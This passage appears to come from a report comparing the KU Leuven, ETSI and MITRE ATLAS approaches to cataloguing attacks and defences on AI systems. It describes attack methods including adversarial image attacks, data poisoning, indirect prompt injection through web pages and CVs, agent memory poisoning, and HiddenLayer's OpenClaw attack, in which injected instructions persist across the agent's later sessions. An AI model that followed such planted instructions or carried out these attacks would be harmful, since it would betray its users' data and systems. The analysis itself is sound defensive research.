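In May 2017 Carlini and Wagner included the filter among the ten defences that they attacked. They pointed out that averaging 3×3 squares is the same as adding one more layer to the front of the neural network. If F is the original network, the defended one is

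F′(x) = F(blur(x)),

and an attacker can run a standard attack on F′ just as on any other network. Changes that move neighbouring pixels in the same direction survive the averaging. On average, the attack on F′ needed no larger changes to the image than the attack on F. An editor could record this with three more triples:

- BlurAwareAttack *is an instance of* Attack
- BlurAwareAttack *requires* FullAccess
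- BlurAwareAttack *breaks* AverageFilter

The ontology also needs a rule that *brokenBy* is the reverse of *breaks*. A reasoner would then give the following answers before and after the editor adds the attack:

| Query | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence and (implements value InputRestoration) | AverageFilter | AverageFilter |
| Defence and (brokenBy some Attack) | none | AverageFilter |
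| Application and (reliesOn some (brokenBy some Attack)) | none | PhotoSorter |
| Defence and (mitigates value FastGradientSign) | AverageFilter | AverageFilter |
| Defence and not (brokenBy some Attack) | none | none |

The third query is the kind Preuveneers and Joosen had in mind, since the warning about PhotoSorter appears without anybody rechecking the application. The last query returns nothing even before the attack, because of the open-world assumption.

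### One paper with two defences

The typed citation "Carlini and Wagner *disputes* Li and Li" leaves out most of what the experiments showed. Li and Li had proposed both a detector and a filter. The detector failed even against an attacker who did not know about it. On handwritten digits, it wrongly rejected 92% of ordinary images when Carlini and Wagner trained it to recognise their stronger attack. The filter worked fairly well against an unaware attacker and failed only against an informed one. Carlini and Wagner also confirmed that the filter removes fast gradient sign changes, so *supports* would be as accurate a label as *disputes*. It is therefore more useful to link the attack to the defence and use the citation as evidence for that link.

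Classifying the filter also takes judgement. Preuveneers and Joosen put it under restoration, which matches how Li and Li used it, but Carlini and Wagner call it a detection method. An editor who followed Carlini and Wagner's wording might file it under ATLAS's separate mitigation, "Adversarial Input Detection". A later query for broken restoration methods would then miss the filter, unless somebody had entered it in both places.

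### Why the old recommendation survives

In the fourth query above, the filter still counts as a mitigation of the fast gradient sign attack after Carlini and Wagner's result. That happens to be correct, because the filter does stop that attack. But suppose that in 2016 an editor had entered the broader claim "AverageFilter *mitigates* Evasion", at the level of generality that ATLAS uses. The reasoner would go on deriving recommendations from it after 2017, since OWL is monotonic, meaning that new facts never cancel old conclusions. In symbols, if a set of statements K implies a conclusion φ, then K together with any further statements N still implies it:

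if K ⊨ φ, then K ∪ N ⊨ φ.

Mathematics works the same way, since a new theorem does not invalidate an earlier proof, but one new result can make security advice wrong.

The editor could add a rule that no defence may both mitigate evasion and have an attack that breaks it. Adding the second paper would then make the ontology contradict itself, and every statement follows from a contradiction, including "PhotoSorter is safe". This is useful as a warning because a reasoner can report the contradiction, but somebody must remove one of the statements before any query gives a meaningful answer again.

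Deleting the old claim corrects the advice but also erases the record that people once had grounds for the claim. Deletion may also go too far, because the filter still works against attackers who don't know about it. Three other repairs avoid deletion: attaching conditions to each claim, running queries that treat missing facts as false, and using rules that allow exceptions.

### Attaching conditions to each claim

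An editor can record each test as an object, with its attack, attacker, dataset, date and result, instead of stating flatly that a defence mitigates something. Carlini and Wagner would then supply several entries for the averaging filter:

| Attack | What the attacker knew | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign | Nothing about the filter | The filter removes the changes |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, images only just misclassified | Nothing about the filter | The filter corrects 80% of the images |
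| Carlini and Wagner's attack, images confidently misclassified | Nothing about the filter | The attack works if its changes are three times larger |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, run on F′ | Everything | The attack works with no larger changes |

Monotonicity does no harm here because later discoveries can't change the fact that the filter corrected 80% of those images in that test. Recording a new attack adds a row to the table without changing the existing rows.

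The table also has a gap, because Carlini and Wagner did not report testing the filter against an attacker who knows about it but has no copy of the trained classifier. A break by someone with full access does not show whether this weaker attacker would succeed. The weaker attacker probably would, because the filter has no secret parts. Anyone who knows that it averages 3×3 squares can put the same layer in front of a stand-in classifier and practise on that, a method that worked 98% of the time against another of the ten defences. This is a good reason to distrust the filter, but an editor should not enter it as a test result.

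A reasoner can safely draw conclusions in the other direction, because an attacker who knows more can do everything that a less informed one can. In Biggio and Roli's notation, if an attacker with knowledge θ₁ breaks a defence, and θ₂ includes everything in θ₁, then an attacker with knowledge θ₂ can break it too. An editor could add this as a rule, so that a defence broken by an outsider would also count as breakable by insiders.

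Datasets need the same care, because Li and Li had tested their detector on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while Carlini and Wagner used handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Carlini and Wagner noted that other researchers had found ImageNet classifiers even easier to attack, so the defence would probably fail there too. But saying only that the defence "is broken" would leave out the difference in datasets.

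Preuveneers and Joosen already record the attacker's access, the dataset and the paper for each entry, which is most of what conditional claims require. Their conversion of ATLAS also includes MITRE's links between mitigations and techniques, which have no conditions attached. A tool that reads only those links would give the same general advice as ATLAS.

The drawback is more work for editors and longer queries for users. Many papers also don't state clearly what the attacker knows, so the editor has to guess or leave the field empty.

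### Treating missing facts as false

An engineer choosing a defence will want to know which ones nobody has broken yet. OWL's open-world assumption usually rules out an answer, but SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF data, can treat missing facts as false:

SELECT ?d WHERE { ?d a :Defence . FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?a :breaks ?d } }

This query returns every defence *d* that no attack *a* in the database is recorded as breaking. The averaging filter appears in the results until an editor enters Carlini and Wagner's attack. Adding the attack removes an answer, which cannot happen in OWL itself.

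The answer covers only the 60 papers in the database, and it favours defences that nobody has examined. It would automatically include a defence published last week, but it might leave out adversarial training because somebody had weakened one version of it.

An editor can reduce this bias by searching for defences that an outside team has attacked adaptively, at a stated level of access, without a recorded success. The editor could also record how far the search for attacks went, for instance that it covered every paper citing Li and Li up to a certain date. For that period, it would be fairly reasonable to assume that a defence with no recorded break had not been broken.

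Finding the latest result on a defence also means checking that the database has nothing newer. OWL's own reasoning therefore can't answer much of what people want to know about the race between attackers and defenders, even when all the facts are in the ontology.

### Rules that allow exceptions

Defeasible rules are rules that hold unless something overrides them. The usual example is that birds fly but penguins don't. For the averaging filter, an editor might write:

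1. If a defence stopped an attack in a published test, then normally recommend it against that kind of attack.
2. If an adaptive attack has broken the defence, do not recommend it.
3. Where these rules conflict, the rule about adaptive attacks takes priority.

In 2016 a program would recommend the filter, and after May 2017 it would stop recommending it. Both papers would stay in the record. The rules also resemble the explanation a security engineer might give for the decision.

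OWL has no rules of this kind, so they need separate software, and someone has to set the priorities, which is harder than it looks in the example. A break that requires full access should not necessarily override a recommendation for a system whose attackers are all outsiders. If the designers of a defence publish an improved version, an editor must decide whether the old break still counts against it. Each such case adds an exception, usually about the attacker's knowledge, the dataset or the date.

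Defeasible rules therefore work well only if the ontology already contains conditional claims. Once it does, ordinary SPARQL queries can answer most of the same questions and are easier to check. The best design for this kind of ontology is probably to store conditional claims, run queries that treat missing facts as false, and clearly label each answer with the number of papers it covers. Defeasible rules would make more sense for a tool that has to give a single recommendation and explain it.

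### HermiT, ELK and the price of a richer language

Preuveneers and Joosen designed the ontology for reasoners such as HermiT and ELK. HermiT supports all of OWL 2, the current version of the language (Glimm, Horrocks and colleagues, *HermiT*). ELK handles a restricted dialect, OWL 2 EL, which leaves out "not", "or", "only", counting and reversed relations. This makes it much faster.

HermiT answers every question by testing whether a set of statements is consistent. To check whether the averaging filter belongs to the class of broken defences, it can temporarily add the statement that the filter does not belong. It then tries to build a situation in which all the statements are true. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the filter must belong to the class.

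Statements with "or" make this slow. Suppose an ontology requires every attacker to have full, partial or no access, and 20 papers don't specify which. HermiT may have to try one option, follow its consequences, and go back to try another if it reaches a contradiction. Twenty papers with three options each allow 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. HermiT has many shortcuts and would rarely need to check them all, but no shortcut removes the problem in every case. In the worst case, the time needed for full OWL 2 grows at least doubly exponentially with the ontology's size, n, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. In OWL 2 EL it grows only polynomially, like n² or n³.

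Lam, Elvesaeter and Martin-Recuerda, in *A Performance Evaluation of OWL 2 DL Reasoners*, tested six reasoners for the full language on 1,920 ontologies from a competition and 21 others, most of them very large biomedical ones. HermiT and Konclude completed the most tasks. HermiT was good at checking consistency, but slower than several others at arranging classes into a hierarchy and at finding the classes to which each individual belongs, which is the kind of task needed to find the broken defences. On the set of 21, most of the reasoners failed more than half of the tasks. Lam and colleagues also noted that many of the six no longer had active maintainers.

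An ontology of attacks and defences would not reach that size soon. If each paper needed 50 statements, 60 papers would need 3,000, and even the 18,000 or so papers that may now exist would need about 900,000. Lam and colleagues would class an ontology with 900,000 statements as large but not very large. How editors write the statements matters at least as much as how many there are.

ELK would suffice for most queries on this subject. Its dialect can express "Defence and (brokenBy some Attack)", although an editor would have to enter both *breaks* and *brokenBy* because ELK cannot derive one from the other. HermiT often cannot usefully answer the queries that need the full OWL language. For example, it cannot usefully answer "defences that only attackers with full access have broken", because under the open-world assumption an unrecorded outsider might have broken them too. SPARQL handles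 that query better than any OWL reasoner.

HermiT would still be useful for catching mistakes. An editor might specify that every test has exactly one level of access, a rule that requires counting. If somebody then entered the same test with both full and partial access, HermiT could detect the contradiction, as long as the ontology stated that the two levels were different. Editors could run this check before each release, so users would not have to wait for it.

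### Upkeep since 2024

The averaging filter had been broken for more than six years when Preuveneers and Joosen described it in their ontology. The example therefore shows that an ontology can record that a defence has been broken, but not that editors can do so quickly. Editors would have to read new papers continually to keep the ontology current, and almost all the value of the third query in the table above depends on their doing so.

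There is little sign that anybody has rerun the 2024 conversion. As of March 2026, CORDIS listed the 2024 paper among the project's publications but no later paper or report about the ontology. KU Leuven may have changed the files without publishing anything. MITRE has updated ATLAS since version 4.5.1, and MITRE (2026) describes expanded threat content and faster reporting of incidents. The ontology would lack these additions unless someone had rerun the conversion.

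D3FEND, MITRE's ontology of defensive measures, has had steadier maintenance. *D3FEND Resources* lists releases in August and December 2025, the first of which added a page for running SPARQL queries. According to the *D3FEND UI Change Log*, users can now also search ATLAS and draw inferences from it in D3FEND. D3FEND has an organisation to maintain it, whereas the KU Leuven ontology came out of a fixed-term research project.

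Other researchers have continued to record attacks and defences from individual papers. *A domain-specific knowledge graph for reasoning over AI security threats and defenses* (2026) covers 780 papers, 13 times as many as the KU Leuven ontology, and uses software to extract the relations from their text.

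## The ETSI standard ontology of AI threats

ETSI began with general terms meant to fit any attack on an AI system or by one, whereas Preuveneers and Joosen built their ontology from individual attacks and defences. ETSI published its ontology in January 2022 as a group report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology*, which gave the views of the members who took part. In March 2025 ETSI's technical committee on securing AI reissued it as a technical specification, TS 104 050. Under ETSI's drafting rules, a specification can impose requirements, marked by the word "shall". This one has a few, including that anyone who follows it must model a hostile AI agent as a kind of threat agent.

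### Threats, weaknesses and vulnerabilities

ETSI took its core terms from its older risk analysis method, TS 102 165-1. A threat is the potential cause of a harmful incident, and it consists of an asset, a threat agent, and an adverse action by that agent on that asset. A vulnerability is a weakness together with one or more threats that can exploit it.

The office spam filter has a weakness because it learns from mail that strangers send. If the office received no outside mail, the filter's design would be just as weak, but outsiders could not exploit it. To call something vulnerable in ETSI's sense, one must therefore have some attacker in mind, as with a threat model.

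In these definitions, AI can be the asset under attack or the threat agent, and ETSI also allows for countermeasures that use AI.

### From a tree to relations

ETSI's older method sorts threats into a tree with four main branches: interception, manipulation, denial of service, and repudiation, which means falsely denying an action. The manipulation branch covers data poisoning and incomplete data, which ETSI treats as a form of information loss.

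ETSI objects that such a tree cannot easily express attacks made of several steps, or relations that hold in one direction only. A pupil should trust a teacher, for instance, but the teacher need not trust the pupil. For poisoning and incomplete data, it therefore adds the relations "modifies" and "is modified by". It doesn't spell out what modifies what, but the natural reading is:

- DataPoisoning *is a kind of* InformationCorruption
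- DataPoisoning *modifies* TrainingData
- TrainingData *is modified by* DataPoisoning

The core of the ontology is a diagram of five further relations. They can describe the dictionary attack on the spam filter as follows:

| ETSI's relation | The dictionary attack |
| --- | --- |
| A system *is an aggregation of* assets | The mail system includes the filter and its training mail |
| An asset *may have* a weakness | The filter learns from strangers' mail |
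| A threat agent *enacts* a threat | A spammer sends spam full of ordinary words |
| An exploit *may lead to* an unwanted incident | The filter blocks genuine mail |
| A countermeasure *protects* an asset | RONI protects the filter |

The description is accurate, and a manager who has never heard of SpamBayes could follow it. However, it provides no way to record what the spammer needs to know or how much of the training mail he must control.

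The last row is the least informative. "Protects" connects RONI to the filter rather than to the attack, so the entry would look the same whether RONI stopped the dictionary attack, the attack on a single expected message, or neither. The ontology also has no relation for breaking a defence, so if somebody found a way around RONI, an editor using only ETSI's terms could not record it. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* groups defences by the attacks they address, including poisoning, backdoors, evasion and model theft, but the ontology has no relation for that grouping.

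The five relations also do not connect one threat to another, although ETSI had criticised the tree for handling multi-step attacks badly. ETSI describes how the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of software weaknesses, marks flaws that are dangerous only in combination, but it does not adapt the idea to AI threats. It defines a relation called "is enabled by", but uses it to connect machine learning to statistics.

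### An equation with an error term

ETSI also offers an equation as an illustration of what an ontology does:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ + µ, where βᵢ ≠ 0.

Y is the domain that the ontology explains, each X is a concept, each β is that concept's relationship to the domain, and µ is an error term for concepts that nobody has identified yet.

This has the form of a linear regression, in which a statistician measures Y and the Xs and estimates the βs from the data. Here Y and the Xs can't be measured, so if Y is "threats to the spam filter" and X₁ is "dictionary attack", no experiment could give β₁ a value. The form also suits an ontology poorly. ETSI stresses that relations such as trust run one way, and a sum can't show direction. A sum also adds each concept's contribution separately, so it would need an extra term combining interception and impersonation to represent an attack in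 which the first makes the second possible.

The error term correctly implies that any list of threats is incomplete. OWL's open-world assumption also allows for missing threats, and a reasoner can apply it. In a real regression, the gap between predicted and observed values gives a rough estimate of how much the model is missing. ETSI's µ gives no such estimate, so an editor cannot use it to judge whether the ontology lacks one important kind of attack or twenty. ETSI never uses the equation again, and removing it would not change the ontology.

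### No file for a reasoner to load

In its specification, ETSI explains RDF and OWL, lists three RDF constructs, and gives one example statement with its reverse. ETSI does not seem to have published the ontology itself in either format. The specification mentions no accompanying file, and its catalogue entry lists only a 28-page document.

A team that wants to use the ontology in software therefore has to write the OWL version itself, and two teams could easily write incompatible ones. For example, ETSI describes AI both as a property of an attack and as the defining feature of a special class of attacker. People can read the text without resolving this, but a programmer would have to decide how the two descriptions fit together. ETSI might also have caught small errors if it had written an OWL file itself. The threat tree diagram misspells a class as "InfornationLoss" in both 2022 and 2025,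 and a query for "InformationLoss" would have failed to find it.

A reasoner could infer little from even a careful OWL version. It could infer that data poisoning is a threat, or that if a spammer enacts an attack, the attack is enacted by the spammer. It could not infer that a second spam filter is vulnerable to the same attack, because the ETSI ontology doesn't specify which classes of system are vulnerable to which attacks. Somebody would have to add those statements, and they are the part of an ontology that needs constant updating.

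### What changed between 2022 and 2025

The 2025 version of the ETSI standard keeps much of the 2022 text. Its most useful correction is to make an AI threat agent a specialisation, or subclass, of threat agent. The 2022 version called it "an instance of a threat agent", which, taken literally, treated AI attackers in general as one attacker. An editor can now enter a particular hostile program as a member of the subclass, and a reasoner will infer that it is a threat agent.

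ETSI also gave the new class the abilities to observe, react and learn. These reasonably describe the automated attackers in the 2026 prompt-injection studies.

The largest cut was a chapter on assessing risk. ETSI's method multiplies the impact of an attack, scored from 1 to 3, by its likelihood, which is a weighted sum of five factors: knowledge of the system, time, expertise, opportunity and equipment. In 2022 ETSI reasoned that if a system serves the same purpose with or without AI, its failure does the same damage, so the impact score should not change. But AI could worsen all five likelihood factors. The 2025 version keeps only the general conclusion that AI mostly affects likelihood. Firms can still find the full method in TS 102 165-1, which ETSI lists as necessary for applying the specification, but most of the advice on adapting it to AI is gone.

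In 2022 ETSI "strongly recommended" rewriting the risk method as an ontology, which would have been a step towards software that could assess a particular system. The 2025 text also drops this recommendation, though it still describes the method's core concepts as "not expressed as an ontology".

Other signs suggest a light revision. The 2025 text refers readers to a clause 4.5 that no longer exists, and to a chapter for more on risk management that no longer covers it. Apart from a 2022 ISO vocabulary, all the dated works in its references and bibliography are from 2020 or earlier. It also keeps the 2022 focus on "narrow" AI, which applies intelligence to only one context, such as speech recognition. That definition poorly describes the language models many firms were using by March 2025, which could score a CV, write a program and answer customers' questions.

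### Prompt injection and AI agents

The January 2022 report predates the term "prompt injection", and the 2025 specification doesn't mention it, though the term had appeared more than two years earlier. The specification uses "AI agent" only for an attacker, so it has no class for an assistant that reads its user's mail and acts on it.

This schema delay is long and has probably not ended. As of July 2026, the ETSI committee's page, *TC SAI*, listed four recent documents on incident reporting, computing platforms and harm from generative AI, none of them a new version of the ontology. By October 2026, the delay for prompt injection had reached about four years.

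ETSI's general terms can nevertheless describe the attack. In the CV example, the candidate is the threat agent, the scoring model is the asset, the hidden line is the adverse action, and the unwanted incident is that the recruiter approves the wrong person. The attack works because there is no boundary between the instructions and the CV, and the description leaves this out.

An assistant with access to tools is harder to describe. Suppose a hidden instruction in an e-mail makes the assistant forward private messages to a stranger. The assistant is first an asset under attack and then, arguably, a threat agent attacking the mail store. ETSI's ontology can represent both roles, because it requires an AI agent to count as a threat agent "when in adversarial mode" and allows the same program to be an asset too. But none of its core relations can record that the stranger is acting through the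 assistant, which an investigator would consider the main fact of the case.

### A baseline standard that names the attack

The same committee did name prompt injection in another document, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. Its introduction lists indirect prompt injection and data poisoning as risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software (ETSI, 2025). In an indirect prompt injection, the instruction arrives in material the model reads, such as a CV, rather than from the user. The standard defines "prompt" and "system prompt" but not "prompt injection".

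EN 304 223 was also developed faster. ETSI (2025) announced its forerunner in April 2025, with 13 principles divided into 72 smaller ones. The draft of the European standard, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), followed in September, and ETSI adopted the final text on 8 December. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. A formal standards process evidently does not have to take three years, although ETSI had a head start because the standard drew on existing British and American guidance, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

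More importantly, EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of granting them. This rule limits the damage from prompt injection, although it does not mention it, and would also limit the damage from an attack nobody has invented yet. ETSI also requires firms to update their security training as substantial new threats emerge, and says that threat modelling should include regular reviews. These provisions directly address the assessment delay by making someone responsible for reassessing deployed systems.

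### How far general definitions can go

The argument for general definitions that are revised slowly is that they outlast particular attacks. ETSI's five core relations did not change between 2022 and 2025, and they can describe prompt injection, which ETSI had not considered. ETSI also described AI as a possible attacker four years before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents were the attackers. Contracts and regulations need terms that stay fixed for years. General definitions also avoid revision delays. ETSI's ontology contains no claim that a named defence works, so nobody has to correct it when the defence fails.

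But this is also why the ontology is of little use for assessing a system. The dictionary attack threatens a spam filter that retrains on strangers' mail, but not one that was trained once on a vetted collection. ETSI's terms can describe both filters, but an engineer must already know about the attack to see the difference. Almost any attack has an agent, an action and an asset, so an engineer learns little from finding that a new one fits the scheme.

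ETSI could fairly reply that the ontology supplies the vocabulary and other documents deal with assessment, but this defence works only if those documents use the vocabulary. EN 304 223, the committee's main standard, does not cite TS 104 050 among its 25 references. It refers readers to the NIST taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS for attacks and defences. Its roles are developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users and affected entities, rather than the ontology's roles, such as data owners and outsiders. If the committee's own main standard does not use the shared terms, other organisations have little reason to adopt them.

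ETSI's general definitions would be more valuable as the top layer of a larger ontology. An editor could put the KU Leuven entries under ETSI's classes, with BlurAwareAttack as a threat and AverageFilter as a countermeasure. The editor could then update the entries as papers appear, while the classes stayed fixed for years. ETSI would first have to publish its ontology as a file and add relations from countermeasures to the threats they stop and from attacks to the countermeasures they break.

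## MITRE ATLAS, a continually updated catalogue of attacks on AI

MITRE now publishes a new version of ATLAS every month, whereas ETSI did not change the core of its ontology for three years. MITRE calls ATLAS a "living knowledge base" and draws its contents from real attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, groups who attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. ATLAS has no formal ontology, but MITRE specifies a few kinds of record and the links between them, and writes most of the explanation in prose.

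### The entry for prompt injection

ATLAS has four main kinds of record: tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies. The entry for prompt injection shows how they fit together. The description and mitigations below follow the summary in *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), a guide by the training company EC-Council.

| Part of the entry | For prompt injection | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | AML.T0051 | code |
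| Tactic | Execution, or getting the victim's system to run something | link |
| Sub-techniques | Direct, Indirect, Triggered | links |
| Technique maturity | one of three levels of evidence | fixed value |
| Description | how the attacker plants instructions, and what he gains | prose |
| Mitigations | guardrails, guidelines for the model, logging | links, with advice in prose |
| Case studies | an attack on an AI agent through a web page, among others | steps linked to tactics and techniques, explained in prose |

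A program can follow the links to find every technique that serves the Execution tactic, or every mitigation for prompt injection, but it gets much less from the written descriptions. In the recruiter's system described earlier, how much harm a hidden line in a CV can do depends on whether the model can also send mail. An analyst could work that out from a good description, but a program following the links would find the same mitigations whether or not the model can send mail.

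MITRE distributes the catalogue as a single text file, ATLAS.yaml, and also in STIX. Its guide to the data, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, describes a set of JSON Schema files, which list the fields a record must have and the kind of value each may hold. The ATLAS website uses one of them to check the case studies that people upload. This check catches a missing field but, unlike HermiT with an OWL ontology, cannot derive new facts or detect that two entries contradict each other.

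The links also give little information about which systems a technique threatens. In a 2024 copy of the data kept by CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, the entry for searching a victim's technical blogs lists its platform only as "ATLAS", whereas ATT&CK uses that field for operating systems such as Windows. EC-Council's guide describes filtering the catalogue for a chatbot or a fraud detector, so MITRE may have improved this since. Without data on which systems each technique threatens, a reasoner could not derive that the office's spam filter is exposed to the dictionary attack.

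### Growth since 2021

The 2021 figures come from MITRE (2021), the 2024 figures from Preuveneers and Joosen, and the September 2025 figures from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The November 2025 figures come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, which cites MITRE's changelog. The August 2026 figures come from EC-Council.

| Version | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
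| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | none listed | 13 |
| 4.5.1 | January 2024 | 14 | 46 | 36 | 20 | 22 |
| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| not given | August 2026 | 16 | 170 (probably with sub-techniques) | | 35 | 57 |

The figures for 2026 are the least certain. EC-Council reports 170 techniques, which makes sense only if it counted sub-techniques too, since techniques and sub-techniques together already totalled 140 in November 2025. *MITRE / ATLAS*, a page by another vendor, LatticeFlow AI, lists the same counts for version 5.4.0 that Vectra AI lists for version 5.1.0. LatticeFlow AI probably copied old numbers, because Vectra AI dates version 5.4.0 to February 2026, when MITRE announced seven new techniques.

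MITRE added about one technique or sub-technique a month to ATLAS between June 2021 and January 2024, one and a half a month from then until September 2025, and more than five a month over the next eleven months. Vassilev and colleagues counted 260 papers a month, but ATLAS doesn't need to grow that fast, because one technique can cover hundreds of papers.

The tactics have hardly changed. MITRE started with 16, including 14 from ATT&CK, and has 16 again after some rearrangement. This supports ETSI's assumption that general categories last. Mitigations have grown more slowly than attacks. Since January 2024, they have increased from 20 to 35, while techniques and sub-techniques have roughly doubled.

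### How MITRE tried to speed up

In September 2025 MITRE added a field called "technique maturity", which grades the evidence behind each technique:

- *Feasible* means that the technique has worked in research.
- *Demonstrated* means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system.
- *Realized* means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The field lets editors enter an attack as soon as a convincing paper appears, without implying that criminals already use it. A bank with little time can start with the Realized techniques, while a firm designing a product for release in two years should probably look at all three levels.

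A technique's grade can change quickly. Researchers had only demonstrated some attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, when VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, found malicious add-ons for it in February 2026. The add-ons posed as ordinary automation packages, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). In March the security firm Mandiant responded to thefts by a criminal group that had used prompt injection against AI coding assistants. Those thefts make prompt injection Realized by MITRE's definition.

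Outside firms have also supplied many of the new entries. MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that secures AI agents and had already published its own matrix of attacks on them. The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all about agents, including planting false information in an agent's memory, changing its configuration, and using its tools to send data out. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", since the attack no longer depended on plugins. Zenity contributed again to the first update of 2026, which covers poisoned data in an agent's tools and the use of those tools to destroy files.

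A larger group worked through MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre with corporate members. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks. Between 2024 and April 2026, this project helped add or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Such firms see attacks that never appear in a paper. But vendors have a commercial reason to report the threats their products address, so the catalogue may grow fastest in the areas where they have products to sell.

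The same project moved ATLAS to monthly releases. Between June 2021 and October 2025 MITRE had published updates in 18 separate months, at intervals of between one month and seven. If the gaps between updates are g₁, g₂ and so on, an attack published on a random day waits on average

(g₁² + g₂² + …) / 2(g₁ + g₂ + …)

for the next one. The gaps are squared because a long gap catches more publications and also keeps each of them waiting longer. For ATLAS's 17 gaps the formula gives 216/104, or about 2.1 months, compared with half a month on a monthly schedule. Monthly releases therefore save about a month and a half on average, as long as somebody has written the entry in time. The saving may be a little larger, because some of the earlier updates may have changed only the website.

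For major incidents MITRE has also begun to publish rapid-response reports outside the usual schedule. The first dealt with OpenClaw.

The ATLAS Knowledge Graph displays the records as a network, so a user can go from a case study to the techniques involved, and then to the mitigations for each technique. In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter described a planned AI agent that would answer questions from this graph, and by August MITRE had a public code repository for it. Users should not need to learn a query language to use the agent, but unlike a reasoner, it may combine correct entries into a wrong answer. It also cannot report an attack that no editor has entered.

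MITRE's work on emulation is more directly relevant to the assessment delay. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that run an attack against a firm's own system, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. The firm can choose which model to test. If MITRE released such a script with each important new technique, an engineer could check a deployed chatbot without first writing a test from the technique's description. In May the code was still awaiting public release.

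### The wait for three techniques

Measuring the recording delay requires choosing a date when each attack first appeared. February 2023 is a reasonable choice for indirect prompt injection, when Kai Greshake and colleagues described how hidden text in a web page could take over an assistant that read it. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed in May 2024 that such text could plant lasting false memories in ChatGPT. In November 2024, Yanzhe Zhang and colleagues lured agents that operate a computer into clicking on pop-up windows, an attack that fits the technique MITRE calls "AI Agent Clickbait". Someone may have tried each attack earlier, so the delays below are lower limits.

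| Technique | First shown | First ATLAS entry | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | October 2023 | 8 months |
| Poisoning an agent's memory | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months |
| AI Agent Clickbait | November 2024 | early 2026 | at least 14 months |

The release schedule explains much of the first delay. MITRE published an update in April 2023, about two months after the paper by Greshake and colleagues, and then none until October. Monthly releases could have cut the delay to a few months.

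More frequent updates would have done little to speed up the other two entries. MITRE published four updates between Rehberger's demonstration and the entry for memory poisoning, and at least five between the pop-up experiment and the entry for clickbait. The delay must have come earlier, in noticing the attack, judging that it deserved its own technique, or writing the entry. An editor could also have filed both attacks under prompt injection in the meantime, so some of the wait was schema delay.

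Even a 16-month delay is much shorter than ETSI's delay of about four years over prompt injection. But agents changed a great deal between May 2024 and September 2025, and a designer who added memory to an assistant during those months and relied on ATLAS would have found no specific warning.

### Whether ATLAS records defeated mitigations

In 2024 ATLAS did not record which mitigations attackers had overcome, and it probably still doesn't. MITRE's guide to its data mentions tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies, but no type of record for tests of defences. Neither the release notes of September 2025 nor Cunningham and Dotter's account of the 2026 changes mentions such a record. A case study may explain in prose how an attacker got past a particular defence, but a program looking up the mitigation would not find that explanation.

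This affects the advice users get. EC-Council's August 2026 summary of ATLAS recommends guardrails against prompt injection, but Nasr and colleagues had already broken two filters of this sort, PromptGuard and PIGuard. Such filters still keep out careless attackers, but a firm whose agent can make payments needs to know that a determined attacker will probably get through.

MITRE could not use the maturity field unchanged for mitigations. A technique's maturity only ever needs to go up, because later failures don't change whether an attack once worked in a real incident. A mitigation may look strong for a year and then fail, and it may fail only against attackers who know how it works. Its entry would need dated test results and a record of what the attacker knew in each test, like the conditional claims suggested for the KU Leuven ontology. MITRE could begin with two or three adaptive tests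 for each of the 35 mitigations, which is a manageable amount of reading.

MITRE's D3FEND ontology, written in OWL, instead links attacks to defences through the digital objects that both touch, such as files, e-mails and user accounts. With names simplified, it might hold the triples "Phishing *produces* Email" and "SenderReputationAnalysis *analyses* Email", from which a program can infer that the analysis may help against phishing. Once an editor records that a new attack touches e-mail, it is connected to the existing e-mail defences, so nobody has to link each pair by hand. This makes candidate defences quicker to find, but a shared object shows only that a defence is in a position to act, not that it still works. RONI and the dictionary attack, for example, would both still touch the training mail after somebody had found a way around RONI.

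### OpenClaw, February 2026

OpenClaw runs on its user's computer and can read messages, browse and operate other programs. When it was popular in early 2026, MITRE had a chance to test its faster procedure. On 3 February the security firm HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack on OpenClaw. *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* describes the attack step by step. Instructions hidden in a web page cause the agent to run a malicious script. The script adds further instructions to the text that OpenClaw reads at the start of each later session, so the attacker can keep sending it commands.

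MITRE (2026) published its report on 9 February, six days after the demonstration. It contained four case studies, including HiddenLayer's, and seven new techniques with mitigations. Six days is a large improvement on eight months, though adding a case study is easier than deciding on a new technique. OpenClaw was also already famous when MITRE chose to investigate it. A rapid-response team will respond more slowly to an attack described in a little-read preprint, because somebody has to notice it first.

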